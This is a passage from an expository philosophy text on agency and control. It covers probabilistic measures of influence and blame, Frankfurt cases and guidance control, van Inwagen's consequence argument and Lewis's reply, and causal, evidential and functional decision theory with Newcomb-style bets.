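The lamp has a 0.75 probability of being on if she chooses up and 0.25 if she chooses down, a difference of 0.5. If the lamp being on is a bad outcome and the two settings are equally burdensome, her degree of blameworthiness for it when she chooses up is also 0.5.

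To find the capacity, suppose that she chooses up half the time. The lamp is then on half the time, so H(S) is 1 bit. Once we know the setting, the remaining uncertainty is:

H(S | A) = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81

The mutual information is therefore about 0.19 bits. The switch is equally reliable in both settings, so no other way of choosing between them gives a higher figure, and 0.19 bits is the switch's capacity. The capacity is low because a switch that worked half the time would be useless, which makes 0.75 only halfway from useless to perfect, and because capacity rises slowly at first and faster as the switch approaches perfect reliability.

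The probabilities alone don't determine the degree of responsibility. Suppose she chooses up and the lamp comes on. If a single hidden fact determines whether the lamp matches the switch setting, whichever she chooses, then the lamp would have been off had she chosen down, and her degree is 1. If separate hidden facts determine how the lamp responds to each setting, there is a probability of 0.25 that it would have come on anyway. Her degree is 0 if it would have and 1 if not, so on average it is 0.75. Both models fit the same observations of the switch, however many we make.

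| Measure | Value for the switch | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Stit ability | Absent | Does she have a choice that guarantees the lamp is on? |
| Difference in probability | 0.5 | How much likelier is the lamp to be on after up than after down? |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0.5 at equal cost | How much likelier did she make a bad outcome, allowing for what the alternative would have cost her? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1, or 0.75 on average, depending on the model | Now that the lamp is on, how close was her act to being decisive? |
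| Empowerment | About 0.19 bits | How much can her choice of setting determine about the lamp? |

We cannot convert one of these numbers into another. If a second switch always turns the lamp on when flipped up, and turns it on half the time when flipped down, the difference in probability is again 0.5. But she can now see to it that the lamp is on, and the capacity is about 0.32 bits.

Repeated attempts also affect the measures differently. Suppose she can see the lamp and, each time it is off, can set the first switch to up again with the same chance of success. The probability that the lamp will have come on is about 0.94 after two attempts and about 0.999 after five. For any practical purpose she can turn it on. Yet she still lacks stit ability however many attempts we allow her, because there is a history on which every attempt fails. Kenny's idea that being able to do something means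 usually succeeding at it fits this case much better.

### Influence without control

We cannot tell from measures of influence such as empowerment whether an agent can get what she wants. One reason is that capacity depends only on how many states she can select between, not on which states they are. A driver at a junction with 16 roads has 4 bits of empowerment over where she ends up next, even if none of the roads leads home. If there are only two roads and one leads home, she has 1 bit, but she can get home. An agent can also have what she wants without any influence over it, such as when she wants a lamp on and it is on and nobody can turn it off.

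Capacity also does not reflect what the agent knows. If we calculate it using the safe's real combination, the burglar has 1 bit of influence over whether the safe is open, as much as the owner has, even though her chance of opening it on one attempt is at best 1 in 1,000. We could instead average over the combinations she considers possible. Every choice then has the same chance of success, and her capacity is 0. This describes her position better, but it requires modelling her beliefs as well as the safe.

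Lewis's account of control also requires that what an agent wants guide what she does, which may not happen even if she knows what each act would do. Empowerment and δ measure only how the outcome depends on the act. So if Alice is certain to fire, Beth has a full bit of influence over whether Dan lives and a δ of 1 for his death by these measures, even if she is too frightened to move.

We could measure control towards a goal φ by taking the probability of φ when the agent wants it to happen and subtracting its probability when she wants it not to happen. For a woman who knows how the unreliable switch works, the difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For the burglar it is at most 0.001, and for a frozen Beth it is 0. The expert dart player scores about 0.8, since she can easily miss on purpose, and the beginner about 0.02. These scores match our ordinary judgements of who is in control better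 than capacity does. But calculating them requires knowing what the agent would do if she wanted something else, and neither a stit tree nor an ordinary table of probabilities contains that information.

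## Alternatives, determinism and control

If Beth was too frightened to move, many people would not blame her for Dan's death. They would be relying on the *principle of alternate possibilities*, that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have acted otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives an argument for this principle from the maxim that "ought" implies "can". If Beth is to blame for standing still, she ought to have moved, which implies that she could have. The argument does not extend to praise, because someone who deserves praise has already done what she ought to do.

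Defenders of the principle usually allow the alternative to lie in the past. A drunk man may be unable to stop himself from punching someone, but he is still responsible if he could have chosen not to drink.

The principle of alternative possibilities concerns what people do, not everything that results from it. Ann could not have saved the house, because Bob's match would have burned it down anyway, but she could have held on to her match. Suzy could likewise have held on to her rock. A counterexample to the principle must involve someone who could not have avoided the act itself.

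### Jones and Black

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, set out to provide such a counterexample. He thought the principle looks plausible because, in familiar cases such as hypnosis, whatever removes a person's alternatives also makes him act. But suppose Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but in fact he acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt would hold him fully responsible. A critic can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty.

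Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action, say shooting Smith. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against shooting, he will force Jones to decide to shoot, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

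To write this as a structural model, let J be 1 if Jones's own deliberation leads him towards shooting. Let B be 1 if Black intervenes, and S be 1 if Jones decides to shoot Smith and does so:

B = 1 − J
S = max(J, B)

These equations are the same as those of the backup thrower case except for the variable names, so the verdicts on Suzy also apply to Jones. The shooting does not depend on Jones's deliberation, because Black would have intervened without it. His deliberation is still an actual cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets us hold B at 0. Jones does not deliberatively see to it that he shoots, because he shoots in every history that Black leaves open.

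The two cases differ because Billy would have thrown his own rock, whereas Black would have made Jones do the shooting. Jones therefore could avoid neither his own act nor its result.

Frankfurt proposed replacing the principle with one on which we excuse a person if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise. We would then excuse Jones if Black forces him to act, but not if Black does not intervene.

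### Guiding without alternatives

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded from such cases that there are two kinds of control. In one of their examples, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls, and she steers right. If she had started to go any other way, her instructor would have taken over and steered right himself. Sally lacks *regulative control* over the car's direction, because that kind of control requires alternatives. But she has *guidance control*, because her own steering makes the car go right. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control.

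An agent has guidance control over an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. The mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. Fischer and Ravizza's chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions* starts from a weak form of responsiveness, which they go on to strengthen into two conditions:

- The mechanism must be regularly *receptive* to reasons, including some moral ones. It must recognise them in an intelligible pattern and not just now and then.
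- It must be at least weakly *reactive* to reasons. In at least one possible situation where there is sufficient reason to act otherwise, the agent would act otherwise for that reason.

Fischer and Ravizza require less reactivity than receptivity because people often see what they ought to do but don't do it, and we still blame them.

To apply these conditions to Jones, we imagine that he deliberates in the same way but has a strong reason not to shoot, such as the presence of Smith's children. We set Black aside, because if he intervened, a different mechanism would produce the act. This is much like holding B at 0 in the structural model.

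One difficulty is that a mechanism can let someone recognise reasons regularly but not the one that matters. If Jones could not recognise the decisive reason against shooting Smith, blaming him seems unfair, although his deliberation may pass both tests. The verdict also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. An addict may count as responsive to reasons if her craving is part of her ordinary deliberation, but may not if it is a separate mechanism.

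### Only the actual causes

Carolina Sartorio thinks that Fischer and Ravizza still give too much weight to what would have happened in other circumstances. In *Replies to Critics* (2018), she argues that whether an act is free depends only on its actual causes and on whatever makes them causes. If the correct theory of causation uses counterfactuals, they matter to freedom only for that reason.

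Sartorio can still distinguish an addict from someone who simply likes coffee, because she counts the absence of a reason as a possible cause. A careful driver keeps going partly because no ambulance is approaching with its siren on. An ordinary coffee drinker drinks partly because nobody has offered her £100 not to and there is no dirt in the cup. These absences play no part in causing the addict to drink. For Sartorio, an agent is sensitive to reasons if a wide enough range of such absences helps to cause the agent's action. Jones can meet this condition even though Black would have overruled any reason against shooting.

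Omissions are harder for Sartorio to explain. Suppose a witness to a robbery decides, out of fear and laziness, not to call the police. He freely failed to call them if the phone was working, but it seems that he did not freely fail to if the line was dead, although he made the same decision in the same way. Sartorio explains that his fear caused him not to *try* in both cases, but caused him not to call only when the phone was working. Kaiserman and Kodsi (2018), in *Review of Carolina Sartorio’s Causation and Free Will*, object that the dead-line case looks just like Jones's, since in each the result would have been the same without the person's reasons.

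A structural model can distinguish the two cases. Let T be 1 if the witness tries to call, L be 1 if the line works and C be 1 if he gets through, with C = T × L. Both T and L are 0, and we have to change both to make C equal 1. By Halpern's 2015 definition, the witness's not trying is therefore only part of a cause, like each arsonist's match. Jones's deliberation, however, is a cause by itself.

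But this does not give Sartorio enough support. Few people would excuse Ann because her match was only part of a cause, so that cannot be enough to excuse the witness either. Under the NESS test, his not trying also *is* a cause, because it was enough to ensure that he did not get through. Sartorio wants her account to be neutral between theories of causation, but the verdict on the witness depends on which theory we choose.

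Kaiserman and Kodsi also question a principle Sartorio uses to tell these cases apart, that the absence of an effect's cause would not have caused that effect. If Jones had had no reasons to shoot, their absence would have caused Black to intervene, and Black's intervention would have caused the shooting. Sartorio denies that causation is transitive here, and the equations support her. If J were 0, B and S would both be 1, and changing J to 1 would leave S at 1 whether or not we held B fixed. So the absence of reasons would not have caused the shooting.

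Their other main objection concerns two people who are insensitive to exactly the same reasons, one because of an addiction and the other because of an odd character. The second might be so fond of attention, and so careless about friends and hygiene, that hardly anything would stop him from drinking his coffee. Sartorio has to say that both are free or neither is, but it is natural to think that only the addict is unfree.

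### How Black predicts the decision

These accounts of control assume that Frankfurt's example works, which many defenders of the principle deny. Frankfurt suggested that Black might rely on a twitch that always crosses Jones's face before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. In the equations, J serves as this sign.

Critics including Robert Kane and David Widerker have replied with a dilemma. If J = 1 determines that Jones will shoot, as S = max(J, B) implies, incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out free and responsible action, will not agree that Jones is responsible. If J = 1 instead leaves S open, as in one of Beckers's nondeterministic equations, Jones could still have decided not to shoot after Black had seen the sign and decided not to intervene.

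Fischer responds by leaving open whether Jones is responsible if his action is causally determined. Black does nothing, so if Jones is not responsible, Black's presence cannot be the reason. This is a fair point about Black, but an incompatibilist can reply that determinism had already removed Jones's alternatives, and that losing them in that way does excuse him.

Derk Pereboom instead changed what the intervener looks for. In his example, Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a moral reason struck him with enough force, and even then he might go ahead. A device in his brain would detect such a reason and make him decide to take the deduction. No such reason occurs to him, and he decides on his own to take the deduction. Since one could have occurred at any moment before his decision, its absence up to then did not determine what he would decide,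 but because of the device he could not have decided against the deduction.

In a case from Alfred Mele and David Robb, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a set moment unless Jones makes the same decision himself at that moment. Black therefore needs no sign of what Jones will decide. The case resembles late preemption, in which Billy's rock is still on its way when Suzy's hits the bottle. But Black must also block every other decision Jones could make at that moment, and critics doubt that this differs from determining what he decides.

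Pereboom's example is more convincing because the device is triggered by something that Joe would need in order to decide differently, but whose absence does not guarantee that he will cheat. Joe did have one alternative, since he might have taken morality more seriously, but that would not itself have been a decision to pay his taxes.

### Flickers and general abilities

Some defenders of the principle look for a similar small alternative, which Fischer calls a "flicker of freedom", in Frankfurt's own example. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he could have avoided doing so *on his own*, because Black would have intervened if Jones had leaned towards not shooting. The outcome that Jones shoots Smith without Black's intervention does depend on Jones's deliberation. If the way he leans is up to him, he also deliberatively sees to that outcome.

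Fischer replies that this alternative is not robust enough to make Jones responsible, because Jones would not have chosen anything different; Black would have taken control of him. The flicker defence resembles the attempt to save Lewis's theory by treating the bottle's breaking as a fragile event. Both describe the outcome more finely to make it depend on the act, but we blame Jones for shooting Smith, not for shooting him without help.

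Other defenders treat the flicker as a sign that nothing determined Jones's decision. They may be right, but then Jones is responsible because of how he came to decide, and the flicker is only evidence of that.

Another way to save the principle is to weaken "could have done otherwise". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car, who still has the *general ability* to drive but cannot drive now. Black never touches Jones's brain, so Jones likewise keeps his general ability to decide against shooting. Philosophers such as Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara compare abilities to dispositions, like the fragility of a vase, which remains fragile when wrapped in padding. This fits Kenny's idea of ability and suits compatibilists, because a silent person can still have the ability to speak even if determinism is true.

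Understood this way, the principle survives Frankfurt's example but explains fewer excuses. The witness with the dead phone line also keeps his general ability to make calls, yet we excuse him for not reaching the police. His excuse is that he could not call in his actual circumstances, and Black imposes the same kind of inability on Jones.

### The consequence argument

Even if Frankfurt is right, determinism may still rule out responsibility. Black does nothing, whereas in a deterministic world the past and the laws actually produce what people do. In *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer (1982) argued that an incompatibilist can therefore accept that responsibility does not require alternatives. Some compatibilists instead keep the principle and argue that people in a deterministic world can do otherwise. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* takes this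 view and calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad way to defend compatibilism.

The best-known argument that determinism leaves nobody able to do otherwise is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* sets out formally. Let H describe the whole state of the world at some time before there were any people, let L state all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, such as that Ann drops her match. In this argument □ means logical necessity, not settledness. Np means that p is true and nobody has ever had a choice about it. Van Inwagen uses two rules:

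Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

The argument is then:

1. □((H ∧ L) → P), by the definition of determinism.
2. □(H → (L → P)), from 1.
3. N(H → (L → P)), from 2 by Alpha.
4. NH, because nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by Beta.

So if determinism is true, Ann had no choice about dropping her match, and nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

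Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta is flawed because it would let us infer N(p ∧ q) from Np and Nq. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, or about its not landing tails, because nobody could have ensured either result. But somebody did have a choice about its landing neither way, because tossing it would have made it land one way or the other. Stit ability behaves the same way, since an agent may be able to guarantee "heads or tails" without being able to guarantee either one.

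Van Inwagen conceded the point and proposed a stricter operator, on which nobody can do anything that *might* make p false. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield kept N and replaced Beta with a weaker rule: from Np and □(p → q), infer Nq. Their argument needs only the premises N(H ∧ L) and □((H ∧ L) → P).

If we understand having a choice as stit ability, then whenever we have no choice about p, and p implies q, we also have no choice about q, because any choice that guaranteed ¬q would also guarantee ¬p. Under determinism, the past and the laws together imply everything we do. A compatibilist therefore has to reject the premise that we have no choice about the past and the laws together, or use a different notion of ability.

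### Lewis on breaking the laws

In his 1981 reply, Lewis first restates the argument with counterfactuals. Suppose determinism is true, and a woman at a meeting did not raise her hand but was able to. If she had raised it, either the remote past or the laws of nature would have been different. So it seems she was able to change one or the other, which is absurd.

Lewis thought this runs together two claims:

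- She was able to do something such that, had she done it, one of our laws would have been broken.
- She was able to do something that would have *caused* one of our laws to be broken.

Suppose determinism is true and a woman does not raise her hand. A compatibilist who says she could have raised it has to accept that she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken. The compatibilist does not have to accept the absurd claim that she was able to do something that would itself have broken a law or caused one to be broken. On Lewis's ranking of worlds, if she had raised her hand, a small miracle would have broken a law shortly before she decided to, and her act would not have caused that miracle. Running faster than light would itself break a law, and no compatibilist needs to say that she can do that.

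The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lewis's reply does not depend on miracles, because the same distinction applies if we hold the laws fixed. The past would then have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang if she had raised her hand, but her raising it would not have caused the difference. The reply therefore needs counterfactual dependence without causing, as with Xanthippe's widowhood, except that here the dependence runs backwards in time. It is a further question whether someone offered a bet on the past or the laws should take this dependence into account.

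### Objections to Lewis's reply

Lewis's own definition of causal dependence makes the distinction hard to maintain. The miracle seems to depend causally on the woman's act, since it would have occurred if she had raised her hand but did not occur when she kept it down. Lewis can answer that many small miracles could have led to her raising her hand, so no particular one depends on her act. Structural models avoid the difficulty, because an intervention that makes her raise her hand leaves everything earlier in the model unchanged.

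Incompatibilists can also object that even the first claim is incredible. We ordinarily think that the past and the laws limit what we can do. On one reading, this means that we cannot causally affect them, which is compatible with determinism. On a simpler reading, we can do only what would not require them to be different, so nobody in a deterministic world can do otherwise. Lewis's distinction shows that the compatibilist's position is not absurd, but it gives an incompatibilist no reason to prefer the first reading to the second.

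*Lewis’s response to the Consequence Argument revisited* defends Lewis against van Inwagen but finds a problem in Lewis's view of laws. Lewis took laws to be regularities that belong to the best overall summary of what happens. According to the paper, this view cannot rule out that we are able to perform miracles. The paper's remedy is a broadly conditional account of ability, on which what people can do depends on what they would do if, for example, they chose or tried to.

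Such an account gives the results Lewis wanted. The woman would have raised her hand if she had chosen to, but she would not have run faster than light however hard she tried. Incompatibilists usually reply that, if determinism is true, she was not able to choose to raise it. Beth's case shows why the ability to choose or try matters even without determinism. She might well have saved Dan if she had tried to hit Alice's arm, but if terror made it impossible for her to try, it is odd to say that she was able to save him.

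Lewis left an outline of another account, which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain in *Nihil Obstat*. On this account, someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, where an obstacle is something that robustly prevents it. A locked door is a clear example, because it would keep someone in even if many details of the situation were different. A compatibilist could argue that the exact state of the universe long before anyone was born is not an obstacle in this sense, since a slight change to it might have led the woman to raise her hand. Whether Beth could have saved Dan would then depend on whether her terror was robust enough to have held her still if, say, Alice had hesitated or somebody had shouted.

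## What a decision-maker controls

So far we have mostly judged agents after they acted, but someone who is still deciding needs to know what would follow from each option. Most decision theorists agree that she should multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use because they disagree about which link between act and outcome counts as control.

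### Three kinds of expected utility

Let P(X) be the agent's probability for X and V(O) the value she places on outcome O. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, uses the probability of each outcome given that she does A:

Evidential: EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

The sign Σ means that we add up the results for all outcomes. A conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, but the first toss does not affect the second.

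Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, refined an idea of Robert Stalnaker's and used the probability of a counterfactual instead:

Counterfactual: EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

This formula works only if there is a fact about which outcome each act would have. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If nothing settles how the coin would land, then "if she took the bet, she would lose $99" and "if she took the bet, she would lose $100" are both false and get probability 0. The formula therefore values this sure loss at 0, the same as declining the bet.

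In 1981 Lewis proposed a more general formula. A *dependency hypothesis*, K, is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does:

Causal: EU(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A ∧ K)

K can specify the chances that each act would produce, so if the coin is fair, the $100 bet is worth −$99.50. When every act has a definite outcome, K can be a list of counterfactuals. In that case, the causal and counterfactual formulas agree if the outcomes cover everything the decision-maker cares about.

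### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case in which the formulas disagree. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose her predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

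| | $1,000,000 in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we measure value in dollars, the evidential formula gives:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

For the causal formula, let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Her choice cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so p is the same for both options:

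One box: p × 1,000,000
Both boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever p is. The counterfactual formula gives the same answer if we rule out backtracking. If we allowed backtracking conditionals such as "if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it", taking one box would come out better by the formula.

Evidential theorists can point out that people who take one box leave much richer on average. Causal theorists reply that the boxes were already full or empty, and that everyone who took one box left $1,000 behind. Lewis complained that the evidential theory recommends managing the news about matters beyond one's control. The two theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because the evidential formula favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

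### Whether counterfactual and causal theories differ

Brian Hedden argues in "Counterfactual Decision Theory" (2023) that the counterfactual theory differs from causal decision theory and is better. Gallow replies that the counterfactual theory is the most popular version of causal decision theory. They disagree about three cases.

In the first case, a woman wants a window broken, and somebody has already thrown a rock that will break it. If she makes the effort to throw one too, her rock will deflect the first one and break the window instead. She clearly has no reason to throw. Hedden grants that every existing version of causal decision theory agrees. But her throw would cause the window to break, so he thinks that by agreeing they abandon their guiding idea that we should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

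Gallow answers that "cause" can mean either actual causation or influence. The agent's throw would be an actual cause of the window breaking, which matters for deciding who should pay for it. But whether she throws does not influence whether the window breaks, and influence is what matters for control. On this reading, causal decision theorists never relied on actual causation, although some wrote carelessly. So Gallow and Hedden agree that actual causation is the wrong guide to choice. An arsonist who is certain that Bob will burn the house down has no reason to drop a match as well, even though her match would be part of the cause and would guarantee the fire.

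Hedden's second case is about acts that are themselves good outcomes. A woman has an hour before dinner and would enjoy a walk. She also hopes that dessert is cake rather than jelly, but it is already made. The walk does not cause itself, so Hedden suggests that causal decision theory ignores its value. But Lewis's formula counts it, because V(A ∧ K) is the value of the act and the circumstances together. Suppose a walk with cake is worth 4, either one alone is worth 2, neither is worth 0, and cake and jelly are equally likely. The walk then has an expected utility of (4 + 2)/2 = 3, and staying at home has an expected utility of (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

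In the third case, the agent is almost certain that determinism is true. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws together imply that she takes bet A.

| | Q true | Q false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Bet B | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

Bet B pays more in each column. Hedden concludes that causal decision theory recommends B, because the decision-maker controls neither the initial state nor the laws. But nobody can win bet B, since Q implies that she takes A. Hedden thinks the counterfactual theory correctly recommends A.

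Gallow replies that Lewis required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every option, and Q is not compatible with B. We therefore have to work out what each bet would pay. Bet B would lose $1. If she is in fact going to take A, then A would win $1. If she is going to take B, then on Lewis's ranking of worlds her taking A instead would require a small miracle. The laws would then not have implied that she took A, so she would lose $10. Let a be her probability that she will take A:

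Bet A: a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−10) = 11a − 10
Bet B: −1

Bet A is better only if a is more than 9/11, so the advice depends on what she already expects to do. Hedden's theory gives the same advice if it uses the same counterfactuals, so his case does not distinguish between the two theories. But advice that changes with her own prediction is awkward for both theories.

### Betting on the past

*Causal Decision Theory Is False* (Ahmed 2010) uses a similar bet to argue against causal decision theory itself. A woman who is certain of determinism must either raise or lower her hand. Let D be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers it.

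| | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Lower hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Because D refers to the laws of our own world, its truth in any other possible world depends only on that world's distant past. It is therefore compatible with her raising her hand, which Q would not allow in the corresponding case. If we hold the past fixed, D has the same probability, d, whichever she does:

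Raise: 10d − (1 − d) = 11d − 1
Lower: d − 10(1 − d) = 11d − 10

Causal decision theory recommends raising her hand because that is better by $9. But she knows in advance that if she raises her hand, D is false and she loses $1, and that if she lowers it, D is true and she wins $1. The evidential formula values raising at −$1 and lowering at $1.

Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the case on, in seminars and pubs, preferred to lower their hand, including people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Wolfgang Schwarz does not share the intuition. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he objects to versions of the case in which the agent bets that the past *causes* her to lower her hand. That proposition implies that she will lower it, so it is not clear that its truth is beyond her control. Ahmed's precise version avoids this problem, but readers may still be reacting to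 the simpler wording.

A causal theorist might reply that determinism leaves the agent no choice for decision theory to guide. Ahmed answers with a case in which the laws are only probabilistic. A proposition about the distant past is 20 per cent likely to be true if she raises her hand and 80 per cent likely if she lowers it. If it is true, she wins $3 by raising her hand or $1 by lowering it. If it is false, she loses $1 by raising her hand or $3 by lowering it. Raising her hand still leaves her $2 better off whether the proposition is true or false, but on average she loses 20 cents if she raises it and gains 20 cents if she lowers it.

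### Betting on the laws

The causal and counterfactual readings differ on Ahmed's other bet. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) describe a scientist who must end a paper by endorsing or denying a deterministic system of laws, L. She cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her, and she is 99 per cent sure that L is true.

Nobody thinks what she writes affects the laws, so on a natural causal reading the dependency hypotheses are L and ¬L. Under the causal formula, endorsing then has a value of 0.99 and denying has a value of 0.01.

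Lewis's counterfactuals give a different result. Suppose that L is true and she endorses it. If she had denied it, a small miracle would have made L false, and her denial would have been correct. Suppose instead that L is true and she denies it. If she had endorsed it, L would have been false, and she would still have been wrong. So denying L would succeed whenever endorsing it would. The counterfactual formula therefore always permits her to deny L, however strong her evidence for L, and requires her to deny it if she thinks there is any chance that L would be false whatever she did.

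Lewis accepted this same dependence of the laws on our acts in his reply to the consequence argument, where it only had to be coherent. Here it would lead a scientist to reject a theory that she has excellent reason to believe.

### Why both verdicts are hard to keep

Many causal theorists would like to endorse L in the bet on the laws and, when the bet is on the past, to reason as they do in Newcomb's problem. Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) proves that no theory of a very broad kind allows both. Theories of this kind calculate an act's value by supposing that it is done and averaging the value of what might then be true. They include all three formulas above, and differ only in what "supposing" means.

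In Elga's version, an agent raises her hand (R) to endorse L or keeps it down (N) to deny L. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, implies that she raises her hand. In a second problem with the same probabilities, she gets a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. Causal reasoning favours N here, as it favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

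Write P_R(X) for the probability of X on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P_N(X) for its probability on the supposition that she does not. We can rearrange Elga's proof into four steps:

1. To endorse L in the first problem, she needs P_R(L) > P_N(¬L).
2. To keep her hand down in the second problem, however large the prize and small the bonus, she needs P_N(H) ≥ P_R(H).
3. If she raises her hand and L is true, H is true. So P_R(H) ≥ P_R(L).
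4. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, L is false. So P_N(¬L) ≥ P_N(H).

Steps 2 to 4 imply that P_N(¬L) ≥ P_R(L), which contradicts step 1. Elga does not say which verdict to give up, and admits he wishes he did not have to choose.

### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

Some philosophers reply by holding the laws fixed and letting the microscopic details of the past vary with what we do. In Ahmed's bet on the past, the woman can then influence whether D is true, and she should lower her hand. But Williamson and Sandgren describe a scientist who is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state. If the laws are held fixed in this way, she may deny that it was, for the same bad reason that there was for denying L on Lewis's account of counterfactuals.

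Their own proposal is to hold both the past and the laws fixed by allowing *impossible worlds*. In one such world, the past and the laws determine that the scientist endorses L, but she denies it. The contradiction is kept as small as possible, so the rest of the world is much like ours. L stays true whatever she does, and under the counterfactual formula, she should now endorse it.

They also offer a solution without impossible worlds, reading the bet as about the laws of the *actual* world. Even if those laws would have been broken had she acted differently, it would still be true that our world obeys them. This reading does not help with the past bet, because Ahmed already defines D by the actual laws.

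Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also keeps both the laws and the initial conditions fixed, using a theory of counterfactuals based on interventions. Schwarz explains the proposal and rejects it in his reply, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. Any view of this kind has to restrict ordinary logic inside counterfactuals because, under determinism, "the past would have been the same" and "the laws would have held" together imply that she would have done what she actually did.

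McNamara (2024), in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, argues that what we hold fixed depends on which question is salient. Suppose you decline a bet on heads while a coin is in the air, and it lands heads. Most people accept that you would have won if you had taken the bet, even though this holds fixed how the coin landed, which happened after your decision. When the question is whether L is true, we should likewise hold L fixed. This fits ordinary speech better than Lewis's ranking does. On Lewis's ranking, if somebody had merely given a defender of L a glass of water, he would have spent his whole career defending a false claim. Elga considered letting the kind of supposition vary between problems, but warned that it is hard to say what to hold fixed when one decision combines both bets.

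Boris Kment, in *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), instead combines evidential and causal reasoning. The weight of each depends on whether the agent thinks that facts beyond her influence determine her action. This theory gives the popular answers to Ahmed's bets and still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But two people who agree about what they can influence may have to choose differently because they disagree about determinism. Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory without adding evidential reasoning, by treating laws as predictors and by using the fact that the theory's advice can change with how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option.

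### Controlling a procedure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. They hold that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. Two systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on it, even if no signal passes between them. For example, two calculators in different cities both show 56 for 7 × 8, though neither display causes the other.

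Consider two identical programs that receive the same inputs and play a prisoner's dilemma, as two copies of a trained model might. Each either cooperates or defects, and gets the following payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the other program cooperates. Causal decision theory holds q fixed, so cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so both programs defect and each gets 1. Under functional decision theory, both programs give the function's output, so the choice is between 3 each and 1 each, and they cooperate.

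We can write the difference as a structural model. Let F be the function's output, and let X₁ and X₂ be the two programs' actions, with X₁ = F and X₂ = F. The intervention do(X₁ = cooperate) does not change X₂, just as moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather. The intervention do(F = cooperate) sets both X₁ and X₂ to cooperate. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *what are the two contradictory theories of how to evaluate*, uses the term "logical-causal model" for this kind of model because F is an abstract variable, not a physical one.

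If the programs are deterministic and identical, one never defects while the other cooperates. A causal theorist can still insist that either program would have got 4 by defecting against a copy that cooperated. The same fact is a problem for stit logic, because independence requires a history on which one program cooperates and the other defects. To keep independence, we have to treat the two programs as one agent who acts in two places, and that agent can see to it that both cooperate.

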